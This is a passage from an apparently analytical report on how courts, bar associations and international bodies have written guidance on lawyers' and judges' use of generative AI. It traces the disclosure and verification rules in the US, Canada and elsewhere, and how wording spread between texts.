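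Later judges mostly copied earlier orders. The *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), from the New York courts' Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts, collects the wording of orders from across the country. The committee worked from a list last updated in June 2025. It used Harvey, a legal AI product, to extract the passages and warned that there could be mistakes.

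The clearest match is among the orders of Leslie Kobayashi, a federal judge in Hawaii, and Jason Robertson and Scott Palk, two judges in Oklahoma. All three orders use the same three numbered paragraphs. Filers must name the AI tool and certify that they checked its work, are responsible for the contents under Rule 11, and risk sanctions if they leave the statement out. Apart from the names and courts, the only difference is that Robertson's heading has "for" where the other two have a dash. Law360 quoted Kobayashi's first paragraph in 2024, so at least that passage does not depend on Harvey's extraction. The committee's list gives no dates for the three orders, and any of the judges could have been first.

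Starr's influence shows in orders that reuse his list of examples, "ChatGPT, Harvey.AI, or Google Bard". Two orders from the federal court for central California list "ChatGPT, Harvey, CoCounsel, or Google Bard", which adds another legal product and keeps the rest in order. In 2023 few people outside large law firms had heard of Harvey, and a judge choosing examples independently would be unlikely to put it between two public chatbots. Both orders still used the name Bard, which Google had dropped in February 2024.

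County courts in Texas extended the same examples with some that don't fit. Orders from Wichita, Hudspeth and Gray counties name Harvey and Google Bard and then "TensorFlow, OpenAI, Bing, and many others", although TensorFlow is a programming library for building AI models and OpenAI is a company. The Hudspeth and Gray orders have the same stray second comma after "Harvey.AI". Wichita County's order lacks that comma but misspells ChatGPT as "ChapGPT". All three echo Starr's point about oaths by noting that the creators of these systems hold no Texas law licence.

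Gray County adopted a stricter version of Starr's verification requirement. According to the UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026), a lawyer licensed in Texas must verify AI output against a source that does not use AI. The order also covers people who represent themselves. Read literally, it would require a litigant who drafted a motion with ChatGPT to have a lawyer check it, even if she used ChatGPT because she could not afford a lawyer.

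Judges in Collin County, near Dallas, took their text from Judge Baylson's order in Philadelphia instead. They changed his "a clear and plain factual statement" to "a clear and concise factual statement" and kept his capital letters in "MUST" and "CERTIFY". His clause on citations, from "each and every" to "accurate", shares 11 of 23 distinct three-word sequences with theirs, a score of 0.48. Their July 2024 order adds a sample declaration that the filer signs under penalty of perjury.

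Some judges have used the same borrowed wording in orders that differ on disclosure. Orders from federal judges in Manhattan and northern California share a sentence under which the use of ChatGPT "is not prohibited", but counsel must "personally confirm for themselves the accuracy" of the results. One judge in northern California, and apparently the Manhattan judge, did not require lawyers to disclose their AI use. Another judge added a requirement that the lead trial lawyer certify AI use and keep records of every prompt. A search for the shared sentence alone would therefore group together orders with opposite rules on disclosure.

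### The Fifth Circuit's retreat

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court above Starr's, considered a similar rule for its own cases in November 2023. According to the UNC Law Library, the proposal had the same two options as Starr's certificate. Attorneys would certify either that they had used no AI in drafting, or that a human had reviewed and approved all the generated text, including citations and legal analysis.

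The court asked for comments, and many lawyers replied that the rule was unnecessary because they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings. In June 2024 the court announced that it would not adopt the rule. The Maryland Appellate Blog reported in *The AI Apocalypse Has Likely Already Hit Maryland's Appellate Courts* (2024) that, among other appeals courts, the Third and Ninth Circuits had set up committees on possible AI rules, while the Second and Fourth had only begun informal discussions.

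Procedure probably mattered as much as the argument. A single judge can issue a standing order without consulting anyone, but a court that wants a court-wide rule generally has to publish a draft, which gives the lawyers who would sign the certificates a chance to object.

### Two Canadian families

Under Manitoba's direction, where AI has helped to prepare materials, "the materials must indicate how artificial intelligence was used". Yukon's requires disclosure of "the tool used and for what purpose". The two courts wanted similar information, but their directions share almost no wording. Fuentes, in Chicago, had required disclosure of the tool and the manner of its use earlier that month. Yukon's drafters may have taken the idea from him, or they may have arrived at it independently because it was an obvious question.

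The Federal Court of Canada, which hears immigration, patent and other federal cases across the country, requires less information than Manitoba or Yukon and is more precise about when the duty applies. Its notice covers AI only where someone uses it "to create or generate new content". The declaration goes in the first paragraph of the document and need not name the tool or describe its use. Parties must inform each other as well as the court. The notice includes a model sentence in English and French, but only the French version has the qualification that AI generated "at least part" of the content.

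A larger group of Canadian courts urged caution but did not require disclosure. Their notices, which are among the references collected by the Victorian Law Reform Commission, have nearly the same title.

| Court | Addressees | Date | Rest of the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Alberta courts | "the Profession & Public" | 6 October 2023 | "Ensuring the Integrity of Court Submissions When Using Large Language Models" |
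| Supreme Court of Newfoundland and Labrador | "the Profession and the General Public" | 12 October 2023 | The same |
| Court of Quebec | "the Legal Community and the Public" | 26 January 2024 | "Maintaining the Integrity of Submissions before the Court", then the same last five words as Alberta's |

Newfoundland and Labrador's court reused Alberta's phrase six days later, and the two titles score 1.00 for similarity of wording from "Ensuring" onwards. Quebec's title scores 0.25 against them because it says the same thing with a different verb and word order. The Court of Quebec works mostly in French, and its English title reads like a translation back from a French version of Alberta's. That would explain the different wording, though a Quebec drafter might simply have preferred "maintaining".

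Nova Scotia's Court of Appeal took the same position in March 2025 under an unrelated title. All these courts strongly encourage caution with AI-generated legal authorities and analysis, but none requires lawyers to declare their use of AI in advance. Alberta and Manitoba have given opposite answers on disclosure since 2023.

### Answering when asked

New Zealand's guidelines for lawyers, issued in December 2023 alongside those for judges, do not require disclosure unless the court or tribunal asks. Singapore's Supreme Court took the same position in an October 2024 circular that covers all the country's courts. A court there can ask whether someone used generative AI and can have that person declare compliance with the circular. The Caribbean Court of Justice took a similar approach in 2025.

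These rules give lawyers notice that a judge may question them about a suspicious citation, which any judge can already do. That notice gives lawyers a reason to keep a record of what the software produced and how somebody checked it. A lawyer who then lies has done something worse than careless research. LoDuca and Schwartz got into most of their trouble in *Mata* by lying after the judge began asking questions.

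The burden falls on the court, which has to notice a problem before it can ask whether a lawyer used AI. In a contested case, the other side usually notices when a cited authority cannot be found, as Avianca's lawyers did. When the opponent has no lawyer or does not appear, the judge may be the only person who checks.

### Illinois and New York

Under the Illinois Supreme Court's statewide policy of January 2025, courts should not discourage the use of AI or require its disclosure. Contrary rules did not disappear immediately. Five months later, the New York committee's list still included an order from the Chicago court section that handles mortgage foreclosures. The order "encourages and applauds" AI but requires a disclosure statement whenever AI helped with any part of a document, even with research, editing or analysis of the opponent's papers.

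New York took longer and explained its reasoning more fully. Its committee saw that individual judges were already writing their own AI rules and feared a patchwork like the one in the federal courts. It rejected a ban because people can use AI without knowing it. It also opposed a separate rule that an advisory council had proposed for the state's commercial courts, mainly because it wanted one policy for every court.

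The chief administrative judge, Joseph Zayas, signed the result into the court rules as Part 161 on 25 March 2026, effective 1 June. Under the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), lawyers and parties "should not be required, upon submitting papers, to disclose" that they used AI. The order comes with a model rule that judges may adopt. Whoever signs a paper prepared with AI certifies that they have carefully reviewed it and that it contains no invented cases, statutes or other material, which gives the assurance Starr wanted without an extra form.

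The effect of a broad definition of AI depends on the kind of rule. The committee's draft of New York's policy covered "generative AI tools", but the final version covers "artificial intelligence tools" and uses a federal statute's definition of AI, which includes far more than chatbots. This mostly protects lawyers by widening the range of software they need not mention, whereas under Baylson's order a broad definition burdens them because they might have to report a grammar checker.

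The committee's guide for attorneys followed on 26 October 2026. The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026) summarises that the guide does not require lawyers to disclose their use of AI, but calls for them to verify every citation and document that they have done so. According to a Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), *紐約州法院祭AI指引 律師提交文件須防「幻覺」*, the guide recommends checking all AI output against established databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis, looking for hidden bias, and keeping a written record of the checks.

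That record would be useful mainly if a judge asked for it. The committee had explained that its policy against disclosure applies only when someone submits a paper, so a judge can still ask later. In practice, a New York lawyer is in much the same position as one in Singapore.

### The case for disclosure

Judges have given several reasons for wanting to know whether lawyers used AI. The weakest is that disclosure catches fabricated citations. A clerk can find those by looking them up, whether or not AI was involved.

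Disclosure is more useful for errors that a quick search will not catch, such as a real case cited for something it did not decide. The New York committee's report cites a 2024 Stanford University study of AI research tools from the two main legal publishers. LexisNexis's tool gave a false answer, or wrongly claimed that a source supported its answer, 17% of the time, and Westlaw's did so 33% of the time. An opponent who knew that such a tool had written the argument might read every cited case in full.

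Vaden's concern about secrets is also hard to address by checking the finished document, because an accurate brief doesn't show what its author typed into a chatbot. Lawyers' confidentiality rules address part of this concern, but they generally allow disclosure with the client's consent, and a client cannot consent on behalf of a competitor whose data the lawyer has seen in the case. Court orders protecting that data already forbid leaks, and Vaden's certificate makes the lawyer think about those orders.

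The best argument for requiring a certificate is that Rule 11 may let a lawyer avoid sanctions by quickly admitting a mistake, whereas failing to file a required certificate is a separate breach that is much easier to prove than bad faith. A false certificate is even easier to treat as dishonest. Judge Starr's wording gives judges this advantage even though it does not reveal whether the lawyer used AI.

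### Grossman, Grimm and Brown's objections

Maura Grossman and Daniel Brown, who teach computer science at the University of Waterloo in Canada, and the retired judge Paul Grimm argued against these orders within a few months of the first one. They began by asking what counts as AI. An order that covers all "AI", like Baylson's, does not make clear whether a lawyer must report using Grammarly, which corrects prose, or legal databases that had long used AI to interpret searches. A lawyer who guesses wrong may be sanctioned.

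Their second objection was that the orders duplicate existing law. Besides Rule 11, a parallel rule covers the exchange of evidence before trial, and professional conduct rules require competence, honesty towards the court and confidentiality. They doubted that one judge's order would deter a lawyer who is not deterred by the threat of losing a licence. They also worried that naming tools and prompts could expose a lawyer's strategy, which American law protects as "work product", and that cautious lawyers would avoid software that could lower clients' costs.

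Their account of detection also suggests that disclosure rules are hard to enforce. Software for detecting AI writing is unreliable, and one such tool had wrongly flagged essays by students who were not native English speakers. Courts therefore cannot tell who has failed to disclose until something else goes wrong. Honest lawyers will comply, but a dishonest lawyer can omit the disclosure with little risk unless a citation turns out to be false, in which case the older rules apply anyway.

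Supporters of disclosure can meet some of these objections by drafting better rules. The Federal Court of Canada requires disclosure only for newly generated content, which excludes search engines and probably most spelling correction. A single notice for the whole court prevents its judges from setting inconsistent rules, and requiring only one sentence reveals no strategy. Ontario's certificate of authenticity does not need to define AI, because it covers every written argument.

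The objection about numbers is harder to answer and has grown stronger since 2023. Grossman and colleagues predicted that generative AI use would "almost surely be ubiquitous" within two years. Once most briefs carry the same disclosure, it cannot help a judge decide which ones to check. The New York committee reasoned similarly when it called AI "increasingly pervasive".

Grossman and colleagues were too quick to treat research databases as safe. They asked whether lawyers must report AI search features "even though there is no risk of fake citations", which was reasonable for search ranking in 2023. Given the Stanford results, a lawyer who checks a chatbot's answer against a database's own AI summary is checking one unreliable source against another. This strengthens the case for a strict verification duty and makes Gray County's insistence on a source without AI look less eccentric. It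 does little to support disclosure, because a judge cannot tell from the sentence "AI was used" whether the checking was any good.

They did accept disclosure rules for people without a lawyer. They compared help from AI to a lawyer secretly writing a litigant's papers, which some bar ethics committees already required the litigant or the lawyer to reveal. New York went further and exempted everyone from disclosure. Its committee thought restricting litigants' use of AI might discourage some from using a tool that could help them, and preferred to educate them. The committee found that most courts only warn litigants without a lawyer who file invented material, though a Missouri court dismissed one man's appeal and imposed a $10,000 sanction.

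The argument passed from the journal article into the rule almost unchanged. Grossman and colleagues had called some orders "vague and ambiguous" and others "overly broad". The committee cited the article, described federal judges' rules as "vague, ambiguous, and overly broad", and found the concerns "well founded".

New York still favours disclosure when readers cannot check the material themselves. Part 161 does not cover evidence, but a subcommittee recommended that lawyers disclose any use of AI to create or enhance it. A judge can quickly look up a cited case but has no similar way to check whether a recording is real. The committee also voluntarily disclosed its own use of AI. According to a footnote in the subcommittee's report, Microsoft's Copilot wrote the conclusion and nobody edited it. The footnote includes the prompt.

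### Which answer is gaining?

Law360 counted 23 standing orders on AI by February 2024, issued by about 2% of the more than 1,600 federal trial judges in the United States. Most required lawyers to disclose their use of AI and to provide a certificate of accuracy. A year later, Browning (2025) still found both requirements in many judges' orders. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) reports that hundreds of state and federal judges had issued or amended some kind of text on AI by November 2025.

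Most of these texts seem to be warnings. Ropes & Gray's tracker has 357 entries that suggest caution and 145 that require disclosure, verification or both, so at most 145 require disclosure. Both counts include rulings in single cases, so neither can be compared directly with Law360's 23. Still, the gap suggests that only a minority of American judges who address AI require disclosure.

In the Victorian Law Reform Commission's comparison, the only courts outside the United States and Australia that require disclosure with the filing are three Canadian ones, the Federal Court and those of Manitoba and Yukon. Courts in eight other jurisdictions do not routinely require it: Alberta, Newfoundland and Labrador, Nova Scotia, Quebec, New Zealand, Singapore, the Caribbean Court of Justice, and England and Wales. The position for England and Wales comes from a remark in its guidance for judges.

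The trend in 2026 is clearest where one body sets policy for a whole court system. New York joined Illinois in June, and the Fifth Circuit had already dropped its proposal after hearing from lawyers. Individual judges can still take the opposite approach, even in New York. Part 161 encourages them to adopt the model rule, but the New York State Unified Court System (2026) told lawyers that each judge may write a different one.

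## How did guidance pass between bar associations?

American bar committees usually cite the earlier opinions they rely on, which gives better evidence of influence than most court guidance does. But the citations are incomplete, because committees also reused each other's sentences without credit. Most committees were interpreting versions of the same conduct rules, which would have led them to similar advice even without influencing each other.

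### California and Florida

The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* appeared on 16 November 2023. According to the Daily Journal's *Generative AI in legal practice*, no other lawyers' regulator had yet issued guidance on the subject. The bar's ethics committee, COPRAC, had formed a working group that included experts, watched demonstrations of AI products and surveyed every lawyer the bar licenses. The resulting guidance is a two-column table, with California's rules and statutes on the left and advice on the right.

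The Florida Bar was drafting its own opinion at the same time. Its ethics committee circulated a draft that November and received about a dozen comments, and the bar's board approved the opinion unanimously on 19 January 2024, as LawNext's *Florida Bar Ethics Opinion OKs Lawyers' Use of Generative AI* (2024) reported. The Florida Bar's *Opinion 24-1* (2024) cites no other bar's work on AI and lists its web sources as last visited on 9 November, a week before California published. The two texts were therefore probably independent, although a Florida drafter could have seen California's proposal on its way to the State Bar's board.

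Florida's committee relied on older opinions about other ways of handing work or data to outsiders. It took its checklist for AI providers from a Florida opinion on cloud computing, whose drafters had followed opinions from New York and Iowa. It also used a 1988 opinion that let nonlawyers interview prospective clients if they made clear they were not lawyers and gave no legal advice. The committee reasoned from this that a chatbot on a law firm's website must tell visitors it is an AI program.

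Other institutions soon drew on the two texts. A white paper from the Arizona Courts, written before Florida's opinion was final, quoted California's introduction and described Florida's draft. Louisiana borrowed California's wording. According to a State Bar of California memo, COPRAC had told its board that the existing rules were "robust" and that professional standards "cover the landscape of issues presented by generative AI in its current forms". On 22 January 2024 the Louisiana Supreme Court's general counsel wrote to the state's bar association that its rules were also "robust" and could "cover the landscape of issues presented by AI in its current forms". The letter is in *AI legal regulation by state*, a tracker from the legal software company Vaquill AI. The landscape metaphor and the phrase "in its current forms" are distinctive enough that the court's staff almost certainly had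 the California memo or something that quoted it.

### Pennsylvania's survey

In May 2024 the Pennsylvania Bar Association and the Philadelphia Bar Association published a joint opinion, *Ethical Issues Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Their committees summarised texts from Florida, the New York State Bar Association, California, New Jersey and Michigan, whose text was written for judges. They quoted the same introductory paragraph from California's text that Arizona had quoted.

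The joint opinion also uses a sentence from California's guidance without saying where it came from. California forbids lawyers to put a client's confidential information into any generative AI product "that lacks adequate confidentiality and security protections". The joint opinion repeats this ban almost word for word, but under conflicts of interest instead of confidentiality. The committees worried that a chatbot might use information from one client's case in another's, and they used California's sentence as their conclusion. Anyone who read only the survey would think the committees had taken a general warning from California, when they had adopted one of its strictest rules.

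The Pennsylvania committees' survey of court cases wrongly reported that the two lawyers in *Mata* and their firm were fined $5,000 each. Judge Castel had imposed a single joint penalty. The Texas and Mississippi committees later cited the wave of sanctions without repeating the error, so they probably did not take their account of the case from Pennsylvania.

### Formal Opinion 512 and the later opinions

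The ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512 on 29 July 2024. By then, bars, regulators or courts in at least ten states and the District of Columbia had already issued documents on generative AI. The opinion covers competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, honesty towards courts, supervision and fees. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* noted that the opinion highlighted many of the same rules as the earlier documents.

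Three bar committees used nearly the same clause to limit what lawyers may delegate to AI. In January 2024 Florida's committee barred lawyers from leaving claims negotiation to AI, along with any task "that requires a lawyer's personal judgment and participation". The ABA committee's version covers giving legal advice, negotiating clients' claims and other functions "that require a lawyer's personal judgment or participation". Mississippi's committee reproduced the ABA version in November 2024. Florida's committee credited the idea to older opinions on nonlawyer assistants, so the ABA committee may have drawn on those opinions instead of copying Florida.

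Mississippi relied on the ABA more heavily than any other state. In The Mississippi Bar's *Ethics Opinion No. 267* (2024), the committee wrote, "We adopt the ABA Ethics Committee's analysis", and reproduced the ABA's passage on how much checking a lawyer must do. Florida also influenced the opinion, through the Mississippi lawyer who requested it. One of the lawyer's four questions was whether lawyers must "verify the accuracy and sufficiency of all work performed by generative AI", which is Florida's wording with "work" in place of "research". Another, about billing practices that "duplicate charges or inflate billable hours", also follows Florida. The committee used the questions as the headings of its opinion, but the main text never mentions Florida.

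The passage Mississippi adopted has since attracted criticism. Under it, a tool designed for legal work "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer has used it before with good results. The commentary *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (National Law Review, 2026) objected that recent experience with a tool is a poor guide to its reliability because its makers keep changing the software. The ABA committee had called the technology "a rapidly moving target" and cited the Stanford study of errors in legal research tools. The commentary also faulted the ABA's example of a lawyer who tests an AI tool on a sample of contracts and then relies on its summaries of the rest, because the example ignores how important the contracts are and whether the sample is representative.

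The objection is convincing for legal research, where one invented case can lead to sanctions. It is weaker for brainstorming, the ABA's example of a task that needs less checking, since a bad idea does little harm if the lawyer discards it. But the sentence treats a research product and a brainstorming session alike. Mississippi's committee adopted the whole passage, including this flaw, and a later correction by the ABA would not change the Mississippi text.

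The Texas Professional Ethics Committee's *Opinion 705*, issued in February 2025, cites guidance from California, Florida and the District of Columbia, as well as Opinion 512. At least three of its passages also closely follow California's or Florida's guidance without citing it there. The table scores these and similar borrowings by shared three-word sequences, the same method used for the judges' guidelines.

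| Clause compared | Earlier text | Later text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cover the landscape" to "forms" | California committee's memo | Louisiana court's letter | 8 ÷ 13 = 0.62 |
| "a lawyer must not input" to "protections" | California | Pennsylvania and Philadelphia | 12 ÷ 27 = 0.44 |
| "verify the accuracy" to "AI" | Florida | Mississippi | 7 ÷ 13 = 0.54 |
| "may be stored within" to "third parties" | Florida | Texas | 11 ÷ 17 = 0.65 |
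| "Lawyers who rely" to "assistants" | Florida | Texas | 18 ÷ 34 = 0.53 |
| "charge hourly fees" to "AI" | California | Texas | 5 ÷ 16 = 0.31 |

The fifth row is the strongest evidence of borrowing. Florida's committee had warned that lawyers who rely on AI risk "many of the same perils" as those who relied on "inexperienced or overconfident nonlawyer assistants". Two committees could easily both compare AI to an assistant, but they are unlikely to have both chosen "perils" and "overconfident" independently. Texas's committee cited only its own rule on supervising nonlawyers at that point.

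New York City's bar took the format of its guidance from California. It issued Formal Opinion 2024-5 on 7 August 2024 (Black, 2024, *Legal ethics in the AI era*), nine days after the ABA's Opinion 512. The legal software vendor Ezel says the opinion follows the format of California's guidance and is largely consistent with the ABA, Florida, D.C. and New Jersey texts it cites. The committee is unlikely to have written it from scratch in nine days, so it probably chose California's format before Opinion 512 existed and added the ABA reference late in drafting.

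| Text | Date | Bar texts on AI that it cites |
|---|---|---|
| California | November 2023 | None |
| Florida | January 2024 | None |
| Pennsylvania and Philadelphia | May 2024 | California, Florida, New York State; also New Jersey's court guidelines and Michigan's opinion for judges |
| New York City | August 2024 | California, ABA, Florida, District of Columbia; also New Jersey's court guidelines |
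| Mississippi | November 2024 | ABA |
| Texas | February 2025 | California, ABA, Florida, District of Columbia |
| Alabama | 2026 | ABA |
| California's revision | May 2026 | None |

In this group, the ABA's opinion has four citations, and California's and Florida's have three each. The ABA's opinion came out eight months after California's, so it has been cited at a faster rate.

The share of all later opinions that drew on the ABA's Opinion 512 is harder to establish. Vaquill AI's list, Internet For Lawyers' *Ethics Opinions Covering Lawyers' Use of Generative AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026) and Oregon's second opinion together give 12 numbered opinions issued after it. At least three of these cite or quote it, namely Mississippi's, Texas's and, according to the Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use*, Alabama's. New York City's almost certainly does too. Oregon's first AI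 opinion probably does as well, since NWSidebar's *Oregon Issues Ethics Opinion on AI in Law Practice* (2025) described it as "similar in scope and content" to the ABA's and "not plowing any new ground". Such counts need care because, according to Vaquill AI, AI-written trackers sometimes list ethics opinions that do not exist.

Some bars passed on guidance by recommending it. An article for the Oklahoma Bar Association's *AI and Legal Ethics* referred readers to Opinion 512 and the Pennsylvania opinion. In *Ethics guidance for generative AI use*, Humiston (2024), Minnesota's chief disciplinary official, wrote that Opinion 512 "joins good ones from Florida and California". A count of formal opinions leaves out these recommendations, which may reach as many lawyers as the opinions do.

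### Consent and billing

Two questions show how much the texts changed as they passed between committees: whether a client must agree before a lawyer enters confidential information into an AI tool, and whether a lawyer may charge for the hours the tool saved.

| Text | Client's consent | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2023 | No exception for consent: lawyers "must not input" the data into an insecure tool | "must not charge hourly fees for the time saved" |
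| Florida | "recommended" before a third-party tool receives confidential data | No "falsely inflated claims of time" |
| Pennsylvania and Philadelphia | "If necessary", for "certain AI tools" | Only a rule that AI expenses be reasonable and disclosed |
| Mississippi | Required before confidential data goes to a third-party provider | Actual time only; an unchanged flat fee may be unreasonable |
| Texas | Lawyers "may need to secure client consent" | No hourly fees for time "saved" |
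| Virginia, 2025 | Not covered | Actual time for hourly work; flat fees need not fall in proportion |
| California, 2026 | Informed consent can lift the ban | Hourly bills must reflect time spent; flat fees may build in the savings |

Opinion 512 is fairly strict about consent. In a column that Vaquill AI describes as a summary of the opinion, Humiston warned that lawyers will generally need the client's informed consent to use many generative AI tools, and that standard wording in an engagement agreement is not enough. Florida's committee had only recommended consent. Florida's confidentiality rule lets a lawyer disclose what is reasonably necessary to serve the client's interest, so a strict requirement would have been hard to derive from it. The committee added that a lawyer needs no consent for an in-house system that sends nothing to a third party.

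Texas's committee used California's and Florida's guidance as models but made both sound stricter than they were. It reported that California "recommended that lawyers inform their clients" about AI use, although California had asked lawyers only to "consider disclosure". It also said that both the ABA and Florida thought lawyers should obtain informed consent "before using these tools", leaving out Florida's condition that confidential information must be involved. The committee described a national trend towards consent but did not follow it. Instead, it relied on its own 2018 opinion on cloud computing, which said that asking the client "may be appropriate" in some circumstances. It made consent a minimum condition only where the lawyer is not reasonably satisfied that the tool will protect the data.

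Mississippi's departure seems accidental. Under the confidentiality part of its opinion, a lawyer needs consent only if the information still seems at risk after reasonable precautions. Under the communication part, a lawyer "must obtain" consent whenever confidential information goes to a third-party provider, which covers nearly every commercial AI tool. A cautious lawyer would follow the second rule.

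Guidance varies even more among texts that cite each other less. West Virginia's disciplinary board advised lawyers in June 2024 to get written consent before using AI tools at all, according to Internet For Lawyers. The New York State Bar Association's task force asked for neither notice nor consent. It reasoned that the lawyer has the same duty to protect the data whether or not the client agrees, as Esquire Deposition Solutions' *New York's Legal Leaders Issue AI Ethics Guidelines* reported. That reasoning is fair for clients who cannot judge the risk and sign whatever they receive, but less persuasive for a company with trade secrets, which may know more about the danger than its lawyer does.

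The committees agree on hourly billing because the rule is much older than ChatGPT. Texas's committee supported its ban by quoting the District of Columbia's 2024 opinion on AI, which was itself quoting a 1996 D.C. opinion and a 1993 ABA opinion. Under those opinions, a lawyer may never charge for "hours not actually expended". Florida's committee cited the same 1993 opinion when it addressed costs. California's phrase about "time saved" gave the old rule a convenient label. Under North Carolina's version, for example, a lawyer may not bill three hours for work that AI let her finish in one.

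The 1993 rule does not settle what happens to a flat fee, and the states disagree. Mississippi's committee wrote that the benefit of any efficiency "must go to the client, not the lawyer", and that keeping the same flat fee may be unreasonable. Florida's committee had earlier suggested flat or contingent fees so that the benefits "accrue to the lawyer and client alike". Virginia's 2025 opinion, which the state's supreme court approved, goes further than Florida's. Under it, the fee rule "does not equate reduced time with proportionally reduced fees", although flat fees must still be reasonable and the lawyer must explain them.

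Unlike hourly billing, Virginia's position gives lawyers a reason to adopt tools that make them faster, but clients may keep paying a price based on slower work. That risk depends largely on whether clients know enough to bargain, so the duty to explain the fee matters more in Virginia than it would in Mississippi.

### Shared rules and the California test

Most states' conduct rules follow the ABA's Model Rules, often down to the numbering. Confidentiality is Rule 1.6 in Pennsylvania and Mississippi, and Rule 4-1.6 in Florida and Missouri. A committee that works through the rules in order will therefore arrive at much the same list of duties as committees in other states. The law firm Thompson Hine observed in its commentary, *Most Recent ABA Opinion Provides Comprehensive Ethics Guidance on Generative AI Use*, that the state opinions covered almost exactly the same rules as the ABA's.

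Shared rules can also lead committees to use identical wording without copying each other. The Pennsylvania and Texas committees both tell lawyers to keep up with "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology", but each is quoting its own state's comment on competence, which uses the ABA's language.

California is a useful test of whether the Model Rules alone explain the agreement between bar associations, because its lawyers are also bound by the State Bar Act, a statute with its own duty of confidentiality. The 2023 guidance cites that statute alongside the conduct rules, some of which, such as Rule 1.8.2 on using clients' information, have numbers that the other states' opinions never mention. If the Model Rules alone explained the agreement, California's guidance should differ from those opinions, but it covers nearly the same subjects. Competence, confidentiality, honesty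 towards courts and fair billing are duties that any legal profession would recognise, and most of California's rule numbers match the ABA's anyway.

Similar lists of duties are poor evidence of copying, because shared rules could explain them. The wording is better evidence, since Louisiana, Pennsylvania and Texas all use phrases that appeared first in California's documents and that no Model Rule contains. Somebody must have copied those phrases.

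California also analyzed the supervision of AI differently from states with similar rules. Florida, Pennsylvania and Mississippi extended the rule on supervising nonlawyer assistants to AI, although Florida's committee conceded that the rule defines an assistant as "a person". California has a similar rule but applies it only to the people in a firm. A footnote in the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) bases the duty to supervise AI agents on competence instead. The practical result is similar, since a lawyer must check the work under either rule.

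The 2026 revision followed a request from the state's supreme court rather than guidance from the ABA. According to a staff report to the State Bar of California, the court asked the bar in August 2025 to consider addressing agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human prompting. The bar is separately considering changes to its conduct rules. The revised guidance cites no other bar, but it is now closer to other bars' guidance on several points. A client's informed consent can now justify putting confidential information into a risky tool. A firm should normally treat an AI subscription as overhead, as Florida's and Mississippi's committees had already advised. The revision also drops the sentence about "time saved", which Texas had borrowed 15 months earlier, and suggests flat fees that reflect the savings from AI.

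States are again the first to write guidance on AI agents. Washington's 2025 opinion includes agentic tools in its definition of AI tools. In February 2026, Oregon's bar considered whether agents may deal with prospective clients on a firm's behalf and answered "Yes, qualified", according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026). California's revision bars lawyers from letting agents file documents or communicate with a court on their own, and ties the amount of supervision to the system's autonomy. Alabama's committee cited Opinion 512 for the general principle that lawyers remain responsible for their work, but the committee's guidance also covers agents, as the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026) noted.

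## What do international bodies and court administrators add?

International bodies collect guidance from individual judiciaries, write a version that any country could use, and promote it through consultations and training. The American Bar Association did something similar for lawyers. It wrote its general opinion after several states had published theirs, and later committees cited it. The two most active international bodies are UNESCO and the Council of Europe's European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ). Neither has power over any court, so their guidance isn't binding until a national institution adopts it.

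### UNESCO's draft

UNESCO (2024) published draft guidelines in August 2024 and accepted public comments, in English only, until 5 September. It planned to launch the final text that November. The draft's introduction lists Australia, Brazil, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as countries whose judiciaries had already issued rules or guidance, and an endnote identifies seven of these documents. Juan David Gutiérrez, a professor at the University of Los Andes in Bogotá, wrote the first draft, and 20 other experts, including judges from Senegal and Spain, contributed to it and to later versions.

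The draft has three parts: 13 principles, advice for the bodies that run courts, and advice for individual judges and their staff. Endnotes to nine of the 13 principles cite UNESCO's own *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its 193 member states approved in 2021. These nine mostly apply general principles to courts.

The advice on chatbots owes more to national judges. UNESCO's draft credits the English guidance for the warning that anyone might see what a judge types into a public chatbot, and it quotes New Zealand's warning that even the best prompts can produce wrong or biased output. It also credits the English guidance for the point that AI is a bad way to research unfamiliar subjects, but changes the wording from "a poor way of conducting research" to "ineffective means of researching".

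The drafters also made choices of their own, such as avoiding the word "hallucination", the usual term for a chatbot's inventions, because they thought it made software sound human. Their advice to court administrators covers subjects that the New Zealand and English guidance, written for individual judges, largely leaves out. They advise judiciaries to assess a decision-support system's likely effects on people's rights before adopting it, and to make the assessment public. Judiciaries should also make sure they can audit the system later, publish a list of the tools they use, and write their own guidelines on which tools staff may use for which tasks.

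### A Colombian judgment and a deadline

Colombia's judges received binding rules that drew on UNESCO's draft a year before UNESCO finished it. The case behind the rules began when the mother of a boy with autism asked his health insurer to waive the fees for his therapy and pay for transport. When the insurer did not act, she filed a *tutela*, a fast court claim for protecting constitutional rights, and won. The insurer appealed. According to the Constitutional Court's judgment on the case, *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (Corte Constitucional, 2024), the appeal judge upheld the ruling on 30 January 2023 and then quoted four questions he had put to ChatGPT, with its answers.

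One question was whether an autistic child is exempt from the fees. ChatGPT correctly answered yes but attributed the exemption to Law 1753 of 2015, whereas the Constitutional Court later relied on two other laws and a decree. Another question was whether courts should grant claims like this one, which was close to the question the judge had to decide.

The Constitutional Court chose the case for review because the issue was new. It sought evidence from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer. In March 2024 it also put the judge's questions to ChatGPT. On 2 August it held that the judge had not violated the right to due process, because he had reasoned through the case and reached his decision before he consulted the chatbot. He had protected the boy's privacy by leaving out personal data, but he had not fully met the standards of transparency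 and responsibility. UNESCO's *AI in the Courtroom* (2024), an article about the judgment, gets this sequence wrong when it reports that the judge used ChatGPT "to rule on" the fee.

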